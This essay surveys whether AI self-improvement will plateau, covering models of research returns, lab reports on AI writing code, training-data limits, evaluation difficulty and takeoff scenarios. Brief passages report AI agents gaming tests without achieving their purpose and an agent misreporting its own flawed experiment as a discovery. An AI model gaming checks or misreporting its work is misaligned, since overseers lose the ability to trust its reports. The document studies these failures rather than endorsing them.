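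Adding AI researchers and automating more of the work can't substitute for each other for long. In the top row, having 11 times as many AI researchers adds less than a third to research capacity, because people still have to finish their half of the work. In the first column, going from 90% to 99% automation adds nothing. There are only nine AI researchers for each person, so total capacity can't exceed ten times that of the human staff, whatever the AIs are able to do.

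A software intelligence explosion therefore needs returns above one for both efficiency and capability. For efficiency, AI labour must more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, the human bottleneck (the limit in the last column of the table) must also more than double.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. Each year, AI gets about 2.5 times cheaper to run for the same performance, and the staff of the leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

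Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He estimates capability returns at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

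To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the runs. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the choice of ranges and the data are old and noisy.

Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it was the lower of the two in 80% of the runs. It is also the number researchers know least about. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency returns. The falling price of open models alone would imply returns of 1.36, while the part of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on scale would imply 0.10. None of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress exploded, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

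The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. It assumes that AI takes over research tasks in order of length, and METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike choosing a research direction. The estimate of how much long work remains comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Counting all tasks over one hour would lower capability returns to about 1.4, still above the threshold.

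The largest omission is the computing power that experiments and training require, so the model can't show whether a chip shortage would stop an explosion that labour alone could sustain. Tadepalli's alternative measure of research effort, which does count experiments, grows faster than the staff, and using it would lower efficiency returns to about 0.8. The model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it treats any superhuman skill at choosing research directions as just a gain in efficiency. Some forecasts of an explosion rely heavily on that skill. The model also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it doesn't describe fully automated research.

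### What the laboratories report

AI already does a lot of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues collect further figures. At Anthropic, engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic compared its models' choices with its staff's at decision points in research, Mythos Preview did better than the staff 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

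These figures measure different things, and most don't measure the pace of research. Lines of code can multiply without any gain in useful results. OpenAI's hundredfold growth is in the amount of AI labour used, and the company didn't give the starting share. Anthropic's fourfold gain is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

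In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its code. In November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI helping to build AI a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true if research gets harder each year, because AI could then contribute a large part of the progress while only keeping the overall pace from falling. The pace would stay steady if AI researchers got better about as fast as the research got harder. The company might also have changed its mind, or its progress might have sped up between the two statements.

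Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to test roughly whether the loop can keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Scores rise about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. If returns to research are 1, progress accelerates by itself once each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5).

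Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold rise in productivity over that span is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. If productivity only doubled, the rise is about 4% per point.

This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but the margin is thin. With returns to research of 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, the threshold would be about 8%, and Anthropic's 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each was worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect is probably growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Many people in the field expect AI to take over much more of the work soon. Chief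 scientists of several laboratories signed a statement, reprinted by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

METR (2026) notes that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems its developers tried, at trivial cost. METR would have expected such tools to speed up AI progress significantly, and is puzzled that they haven't so far.

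Part of the explanation may be that AI speeds up only some parts of the work. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the computing power, cutting one to a thousandth of its original use lowers the total by just under half. Progress is fast at first, then stalls until the other process improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking a result costs little, as in making a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains in designing new kinds of model, where testing an idea can require an expensive training run.

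## Can AI go beyond what it was taught and what can be tested?

Even with plenty of researchers and chips, AI could stall near human level if it relied on people for something that neither could replace. Language models learn from human-written text, which uses concepts that people invented, and developers improve the models with tests that people know how to score. Researchers have proposed that each of these dependencies could cause a plateau.

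### Is human text running out?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Larger models need more text, and Genewein and colleagues consider it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on. They cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues (2024) that the supply could run out within this decade. Pictures and video might last longer, but people may not produce those fast enough either.

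AI can write much more text than people can, but early experiments suggested that its text was a poor substitute for human writing as training data. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and the models got steadily worse, an effect known as model collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes it as a loss of variety that builds up over the generations.

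When models train on text written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and each new model trains on a thousand documents written by the previous model, which mentions the fact as often as its own training data did. There is about a 37% chance that the first thousand documents don't mention the fact at all, and then no later model can recover it. After five generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 73%.

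This assumes that developers throw the original text away, which they have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the models stopped getting worse if each generation trained on the human text as well as the generated text. But Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even a tiny share of generated text could stop a model from benefiting from more data. The two results are compatible, since a model can avoid getting worse without improving. Neither team checked the generated text before training on it, and checking makes a big difference.

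### Learning from checked answers

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. Its developer can have it try 100 times, keep only the answers that pass a check and train the next model on those. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.4%, so the training data will be much better than the model's usual work. Singh and colleagues (2023) used this method on mathematics and programming problems, and it worked better than training on human solutions alone.

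The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a similar way. Before each move it searched ahead, using what it had learned so far to choose which lines of play to explore. It then trained itself to prefer the moves the search had found, which made the next search better. It needed no human games to learn from, because the rules of chess or Go determine who has won.

These methods get their new information from the check, so they are only as good as the checker. The table shows the share of passing answers that are correct, assuming the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

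| Attempts that succeed | Checker accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 71% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 1% |

The harder a problem is for the model, the more accurate the checker has to be. A checker that accepts 1% of bad answers works well on problems the model solves one time in five. But on problems the model solves one time in a thousand, more than nine in ten of the answers that pass are wrong.

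A model that has to check its own work tends to stop improving early. Zhang and colleagues cite Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains end after a few rounds. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback often made it worse. Those models were much weaker than today's, but even the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, needs outside benchmarks to identify which versions are better.

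Zhang and colleagues suspect that the early plateaus have a deeper cause. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that a machine below some critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while one above it could build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can form and use an adequate description of its own workings. They say nobody has a measure of complexity that would locate the threshold. AlphaZero became far better than people at chess without a description of its own workings, although it never improved its own learning method. An unreliable checker seems enough to explain most of the early plateaus.

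Developers can turn computing power into training data where a reliable checker or simulator exists, and they already do so on a large scale. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often consist of practice on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as learning from general text, or more. They expect a data shortage to slow progress at most. That seems right for programming and mathematics, but it is less convincing for skills such as negotiation, where a good simulator would have to simulate people realistically.

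### The abstraction barrier

More data may not help if all of it describes the world using the same concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors at Google DeepMind, has proposed that AI trained mainly on human writing may face an "abstraction barrier", able to recombine human concepts but not to form fundamentally new ones. Such an AI could still be superhuman in speed and memory.

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. In their view, today's models learned concepts like force and causality from people rather than discovering them, and people needed thousands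 of years of observation and experiment to develop those concepts.

The conclusion is plausible, but a model trained on those texts would lack both modern concepts and the observations that led people to them. For example, nobody had yet measured the small drift in Mercury's orbit that general relativity later explained. No individual from that time could have reached general relativity by thought alone either, so the model's failure wouldn't reveal a weakness specific to AI.

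Calculus would be a fairer test, because inventing it didn't require new measurements. If the model invented calculus, that would be strong evidence against the barrier, while failure after long effort, despite knowing all the mathematics Newton started from, would be some evidence for it. Nobody can run the experiment at full scale, because far too little text survives from before Newton.

Lerchner also has a philosophical reason to expect a barrier. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that a physical process counts as computation only when someone has divided its continuous states into symbols, as when a chip's voltages are divided into 1s and 0s. It also argues that only a being with experiences can make such a division. The paper is about whether AI could be conscious, so it implies a limit on ability only if we also assume that nothing without experiences could find a useful new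 way to divide up the world. That assumption is doubtful, because a program can sort measurements into whatever groups make its predictions most accurate, and the predictions are equally accurate whether or not the program experiences anything.

The barrier could still exist simply because predicting human text rewards a model for using human concepts. In that case, a different kind of training might remove it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI may need to form concepts directly from sensor data and test them against the world. Having to run experiments would then slow AI's improvement without capping its abilities.

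### Did the mathematics of 2026 need new concepts?

AI solved many famous problems in 2026, and it seems not to have needed new concepts for at least one of them.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another list of the same length. For example, one such rule turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*), and subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it. The Jacobian determinant describes how much a rule stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, other polynomials can always undo the rule.

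By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. Checking it only requires calculating the determinant and finding two different lists that the rule turns into the same one. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The search must have taken considerable insight, but the result contains no concept that people lacked, and someone from 1939 could have understood it.

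The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which AI proved, is a harder case. The conjecture is roughly that if a fairly simple function of many yes-or-no inputs varies noticeably, at least one input has a noticeable influence on it. This implies that quantum computers can offer enormous speed-ups only on problems with special structure. Because the conjecture is true, no single example could have settled it.

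The proof could contain a new concept, but we can't tell from its passing the checker Lean. Every definition in Lean is built from earlier ones, even for concepts that were new when people introduced them, such as the mathematical idea of a group. A better sign would be mathematicians using a definition from the proof on other problems, which could take years to become clear.

These results also make the barrier less important as a cause of a plateau near human level. Mathematicians had all the concepts they needed for the Jacobian counterexample but didn't find it in 87 years. If AI can find such results by recombining what people already know, even an AI that never formed a new concept could go well beyond human ability in mathematics.

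### Do AI researchers have new ideas?

The evidence from AI research is less favourable. Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

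This fits the abstraction barrier, but it also fits simpler explanations. A model that stops at its first attempt will tend to produce familiar ideas, whether or not it could have produced others. Many of the failures also had little to do with originality. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment on other models but capped their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a discovery about the models. Scores may also be rising quickly. The best average was 65% in October, and Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November, although the two rounds may not be strictly comparable.

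Another Epoch AI test, InnovationEval, measures invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to develop a new training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gain, adjusted for slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods.

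As well as lacking ideas, the agents struggled to get a known method to work. Newer models that had evidently memorised the paper still didn't match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the full text. An agent with that problem would probably fail with a new method too. The test has also covered only one paper so far.

A much larger experiment let 936 agents choose their own hypotheses within broad themes and write one study each. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human papers. The agents' work scored higher on rigour and clarity. The 20% figure is some evidence that AI can form new concepts, but it is weaker evidence if most of those studies introduced new methods or problem settings instead.

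In a survey described in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. Models that reasoned before answering explored a wider range of ideas than models that answered immediately, which kept suggesting similar ideas. But no model proposed a null hypothesis (that some effect doesn't exist) without prompting, whereas people propose them more freely.

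Sometimes an AI has a good idea and doesn't pursue it. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, describes two models that tried to speed up the training of a small image classifier. They improved on the starting program by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both also considered starting the training on smaller images, which had let Fable break the record, but neither tried it. Here the models lacked the judgement to tell which of their ideas were worth testing.

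In AI as Normal Technology's study *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, both agents had similar trouble. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Their own reviews identified many of the problems that experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with over half the budget unspent. This is weak evidence by itself, because the sample was small and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. R&D World adds that team members had already said publicly that they thought imminent recursive self-improvement was unlikely.

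### A loop can only improve what it can measure

Judgement matters for recursive self-improvement because someone or something has to decide which changes to keep. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. If the tests used to choose changes are poor, the system will stall or get better at the wrong thing. AI agents under pressure to succeed sometimes find ways to pass a test without achieving its purpose.

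AI does very well at research when results can be clearly scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to fix ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Because the agents could try a method, see the score and try again, they could make progress without being able to predict which ideas would work.

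The results are very different when AI has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

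With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. Random guessing would match the experts on at least 60% of the pairs about 4% of the time, so even the best model may have had little skill. The November scores are therefore poor evidence that newer models have got worse, but they suggest that models' judgement about research hasn't improved along with their mathematics and programming.

A modest weakness in judgement compounds when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose AI researchers produce 1,024 proposals and compare them in pairs in a ten-round knockout tournament. If each comparison is right 60% of the time, the best proposal wins 0.6% of the time. At 77% accuracy it wins about 7% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Repeating each comparison would help only if the mistakes were random, and a model may make the same mistake each time.

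This matters most when each proposal requires a large training run. A developer may then be able to afford only a few of the 1,024, and most of them will be poor choices.

### Can AI learn judgement?

Evans found that AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists in the survey, and telling the models to answer as a scientist barely helped. The researchers then trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on the scientists' ratings. It beat the leading models by up to 27% and agreed with the ratings about as well as human peer reviewers agree with one another. AI therefore seems able to learn this kind of judgement, at least up to the human level.

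This method seems less likely to take AI much further. The scientists surveyed preferred ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model trained on their ratings would learn those preferences. If developers used that model to choose ideas for the next generation of AI, they would favour safe, familiar ones. The result might look like an abstraction barrier even if the AI was capable of more original work.

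Judges can also do better by checking more than the written paper. In the experiment with 936 agents, one group set up its own journal, and running the code and data exposed errors that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. Such checks help more in judging whether a finding is true than whether it is important.

Measuring AI raises the same problem, because people can't easily write an exam for something that knows more than they do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AIs could set problems for one another or compete directly, as chess programs do, but nobody knows how to make a practical set of such contests that measures general ability instead of skill at the contests themselves. As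 an alternative, they suggest judging AI by open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, but success at these is rare and slow to appear.

Evaluation seems the most serious of the three obstacles because the best remedy for a shortage of data also depends on it. It would probably stop progress at different levels in different fields. A proof checker works just as well on proofs that no person could have found, so AI could keep improving at mathematics far beyond human ability. In fields that rely on expert opinion, AI might level off near the experts' ability until it has better evidence to learn from.

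That evidence can come from results. A developer could record which research projects succeeded and train a model to predict success from the original proposals, so that the model's judgement could surpass the experts'. But if a typical project takes six months, the developer has to wait six months to check the model's latest predictions.

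## What would each kind of plateau mean for takeoff?

Official scenarios tend to sort the future by how fast AI improves. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. But a slowdown that happens because minds can't get any better has very different results from one caused by delays in building chip factories. The table compares five kinds of plateau.

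| Kind of plateau | Speed of takeoff | Height | One developer's lead | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AIs level off near human level, but their number grows | Years | Above human organisations, at least on work that divides well | Goes to whoever has the most chips | Years |
| Ability rises, but its usefulness levels off | Perhaps fast in the laboratory, slow outside | High in ability, lower in effect | Small, except in contests | Long for the economy, short for security |
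| Progress stalls at a bottleneck, then resumes | Slow, then perhaps sudden | Little changed by the stall | Shrinks during the stall | Some extra years |
| A software-driven rise stops far above human level | Months or a few years | Very high | Large, perhaps decisive | Months |
| Growth continues at a capped rate | Steady, perhaps very fast | Not limited by the cap | Constant in months, growing in ability | The same for every doubling |

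### Many minds near human level

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that the economic gains from AI could be huge even if no AI ever becomes much cleverer than the cleverest people, because computers have advantages that depend little on raw intelligence. For example, a society can add artificial minds by investing part of its output in data centres and robots, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city.

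Another advantage is finding the small tricks that make a factory efficient. Smith imagines every company improving its production five times faster than today. If a firm now cuts its costs by 3% a year, they fall by 26% in ten years. At five times the pace, they would fall by 78%. Lagging firms could also catch up sooner, which would benefit customers but might give leading firms less reason to innovate. If the world also follows "cloud laws" too complex for people to grasp, AI could open up new areas of science without being better than people at the old ones.

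Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the falling cost of computation. They expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends in chips and software continue. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The tokens used on the Navier–Stokes proof, worth $6.5 million in 2026, would cost about six dollars by 2036. Today's most expensive AI work would become cheap even if no better AI ever appeared. If software also stopped getting more efficient and only chips improved, the billion-dollar job would still cost about $17 million after ten years.

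*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts something like a century of technological progress in a decade, even without a software feedback loop, and even if computing power soon stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. The prediction applies once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, so it would fail if AI levelled off just short of that. But sceptics of an intelligence explosion have not ruled out such rapid progress. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, none of their formal results limits what modest, human-directed self-improvement could achieve.

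A takeoff of this kind would probably be gradual, because it would depend on building data centres, which outsiders can see and count. If every developer's best AI were about equally able, a developer with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many AIs, but its rivals would know roughly how far behind they were.

### Ability without much use

If ability keeps rising but further gains stop being useful, takeoff could be fast on tests but hard to notice elsewhere. In the extreme case of intelligence saturation, the economy could grow only as fast as its factories, robots and other physical inputs.

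A lead in ability would matter little in areas where everyone was already close to the irreducible error. A country could ignore a rival's slightly better economic forecasts, for example. But a small advantage can decide who wins a contest, so the country could not ignore a rival's slightly better hacking. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use much more of it, and both may need the best models available.

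Saturation would slow takeoff itself only if better AI stopped being useful for AI research. The loop of AI improving AI would then slow, and ability would level off too. If better AI stopped being useful only in other areas, laboratories could make rapid progress with few outward signs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little until a company decided to release something. In that case, weak economic growth would be poor evidence that AI had reached a plateau.

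### When one loop stalls

AI could improve AI through better software, better chip technology or the production of more chips. Forethought describes three types of intelligence explosion, which differ in how many of these loops they need:

- In a software intelligence explosion, better software is enough by itself.
- In an AI-technology explosion, AI has to improve both software and chip technology.
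- In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also have to build more chips, so the loop runs through the whole industrial chain.

Each loop must eventually level off, but they can do so at different times. If software stopped improving, better chips would still run the existing software faster, and more chips would run more copies of it. We can roughly estimate the effect of a stall from recent growth rates.

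| What keeps growing | Effective compute grows each year by a factor of | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, chip technology and spending on chips | 11 | 2.9 years |
| Chip technology and spending | 3.75 | 5.2 years |
| Software efficiency only | 3 | 6.3 years |
| Spending only | 2.5 | 7.5 years |

By this measure, the next thousandfold increase would take less than twice as long if software progress stopped completely. But these rates come from a period when people did most of the research, so they don't show how fast any loop would run once AI took over that work. The loops through hardware would probably be slower, because each round takes longer. Spending might also fall if investors decided progress was over.

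A temporary stall would delay takeoff but could also make it faster, because other inputs can build up in the meantime. If software stalled for four years while chips and spending kept growing, computing power would increase about 200-fold. A developer that then found a better method could immediately apply it with far more computing power than anyone has today. The previous leader might not benefit, because its rivals would have had four years to catch up, and any of them could make the breakthrough.

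### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how a loop can start to amplify itself and later stop. The main quantity is a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

The symbols describe what happens after a small gain in AI's research ability:

- *a* is how much the gain could raise the productivity of later research.
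- χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system.
- σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress.

Suppose an advance could make research 10% more productive, but only 60% of that benefit survives, and the next advance becomes 4% harder. The surviving benefit is 6%, so R is 6% divided by 4%, or 1.5. Small advances lead to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. More money or staff speeds up progress but doesn't change R in this model.

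To produce a timeline, Burtsev uses a scale of capability with today's AI at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the current research paradigm at 1. Without feedback, the speed of progress falls with the square of the distance left to the limit, and AGI arrives in 2050, a date Burtsev chose to match expert surveys. With feedback, each improvement takes half a year to affect research. The share of each improvement that survives starts at half and rises towards the whole as AI improves.

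The table shows the results for different values of *a*. The values of R follow from Burtsev's formula.

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

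Even the weakest feedback, which never comes close to amplifying itself, brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. The strongest shortens the time between AGI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than half a year. Even the strongest feedback is self-limiting, because the difficulty of progress grows without bound as capability approaches 1, and R falls below 1 at a capability of about 0.87, shortly after superintelligence.

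Burtsev presents these figures as illustrations, since nobody has measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder. The 72 years depend heavily on placing superintelligence near the limit. Placing it at 0.6 instead of 0.8 would cut the passage without feedback to 12 years. The experts who gave dates around 2050 may also have already allowed for AI's help with research, in which case the "no feedback" timeline includes some feedback. The more useful result is that feedback too weak to cause an explosion can still shorten the passage by decades.

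The limit of 1 applies to one research paradigm, so a breakthrough could raise it. Suppose capability has reached 0.9 and *a* is 3. R is then only 0.15, and progress has nearly stopped. If a discovery raised the limit to 2, R would rise to 1.65, and the system would start to amplify itself.

A shortage of chips could have the opposite effect. In one version of the model, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. If developers reach AGI with twice the computing power it needs, the remaining 50-fold increase takes over 15 years, however good the software. At the recent growth rate of 3.75-fold a year, it would take about three years, which is still several times longer than the passage in the strongest case.

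### A fast rise to a high ceiling

A ceiling on software progress gives little protection during takeoff if it is high enough and software improves quickly enough. In Burtsev's strongest case, a rival six months behind would not quite have reached AGI when the leader reached superintelligence. For this reason, Ord expects recursive self-improvement to make winner-take-all competition more likely. Bigger jumps between successive models would also leave society no chance to learn from harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

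If both developers reached the same ceiling, the rival would catch up half a year after the leader stopped, unless the leader had used its advantage to prevent this. But Ord warns that explosions need not all end at the same level. A developer that started later with a better design could therefore end up with more capable AI than the first.

Sharing research also affects a developer's lead and the speed of takeoff. In Burtsev's model, a field can amplify its own progress even if no single developer can. If two developers each have an R of 0.7 from their own advances and gain another 0.4 from each other's, together they have an R of 1.1.

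Burtsev compares a field of closed laboratories with an open one. The first superintelligence comes 6.1 years after the first AGI in the closed field and 2.8 years after it in the open field, even though the open field puts in 20% less research effort. In the closed field, the leading laboratory gradually pulls ahead. Secrecy might therefore slow takeoff while increasing one developer's advantage, but the size of both effects depends on how much developers actually learn from one another.

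### Growth at a capped rate

If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth may settle at a steady rate, as in the third of Ord's four phases. Society would then have the same amount of time to prepare for each doubling in ability, though that time might be very short.

A cap on the pace of growth gives people useful time only if it is low. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law. At the current rate, effective compute grows about a hundredfold in that time. With a cap at ten times the current pace, it would grow by 20 orders of magnitude before the law passed. Forethought estimates that only about 23 are available with energy captured on Earth. Growth that fast would have to end within a few years, so the cap would matter much less than the ceiling.

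*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid progress will force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about issues such as new weapons of mass destruction and whether digital beings deserve moral consideration. A steady rate of progress would make the timing of these decisions easier to predict, but people would still have to make many of them at once.

If a developer stays six months ahead, its lead in ability depends on the growth rate. Six months makes it 1.4 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, and 4 times as capable if ability doubles every three months. The length of each round matters for the same reason. In Burtsev's model, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of R per round. With an R of 1.5, it could grow up to 2.25-fold in a year of six-month rounds, or up to 130-fold in a year of one-month rounds.

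### Could anyone see a plateau coming?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that AI might already be starting to level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons that METR had measured for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve was steepest in June 2025 and then began to flatten. Its average squared error was less than a tenth that of METR's exponential curve.

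This kind of S-curve is steepest at half its final height, so this one implied that time horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours when the model was released that August. In the spring of 2026 it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The curve had fitted past data very closely, but its forecast of a plateau proved wrong within months.

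The close fit was weaker evidence than it looked, because Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimise the same error they reported, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the time horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Their explanation of the trend could still be right even though the S-curve failed. They suggest that the apparent exponential combines several S-curves, such as one for basic language models and another for training in step-by-step reasoning. Ability is the product of these components, so its percentage growth rate drops whenever one levels off, unless a new breakthrough replaces it. On this view, people could notice growth slowing but couldn't predict whether another breakthrough would arrive in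 time. So far the trend has sped up, according to METR estimates cited by Tadepalli, with the time horizon doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole but every 131 days from 2023 on.

It may be hard to tell whether the trend has continued since then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 test tasks are that long. If the published time horizons level off, a shortage of long test tasks could be the reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data with other statistical models and questions how useful time horizons are as a measure of ability.

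Better tests would not completely solve the problem. Ord points out that whether growth explodes depends on the returns at every level of ability, including levels that nobody has reached. Returns to research could stay at 1.5 while ability rose a thousandfold, then collapse at the next doubling. Returns of 0.9 could also rise above 1 after a new discovery. Past returns are least informative near the dividing line of 1, where a small measurement error can change the prediction from a plateau to an explosion.

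The generation times that Ord wants companies to report could still help to distinguish these possibilities, especially alongside the gain from each round. If rounds stop getting shorter but each brings the same percentage gain, the growth rate has reached a cap. If the gains shrink, the loop is slowing, perhaps because a ceiling is near.

Tadepalli's model suggests that the most valuable thing to measure is how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. Knowing the share of research that AI has automated would also help, but outsiders can't yet measure it well. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each,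 but has published only the combined figures.

Burtsev would measure the feedback directly by estimating how much improvements in AI raise the productivity of later research, and how much of that benefit reaches the next system. A company could test part of this by giving some research teams last year's model and others the current one, then comparing their results.

In Burtsev's model, such measurements could reveal a coming plateau, because R starts falling long before capability levels off. With the strongest feedback, R peaks when capability is only about 0.2, and capability keeps accelerating well past that point. But a breakthrough that moved the limit could make R rise again.
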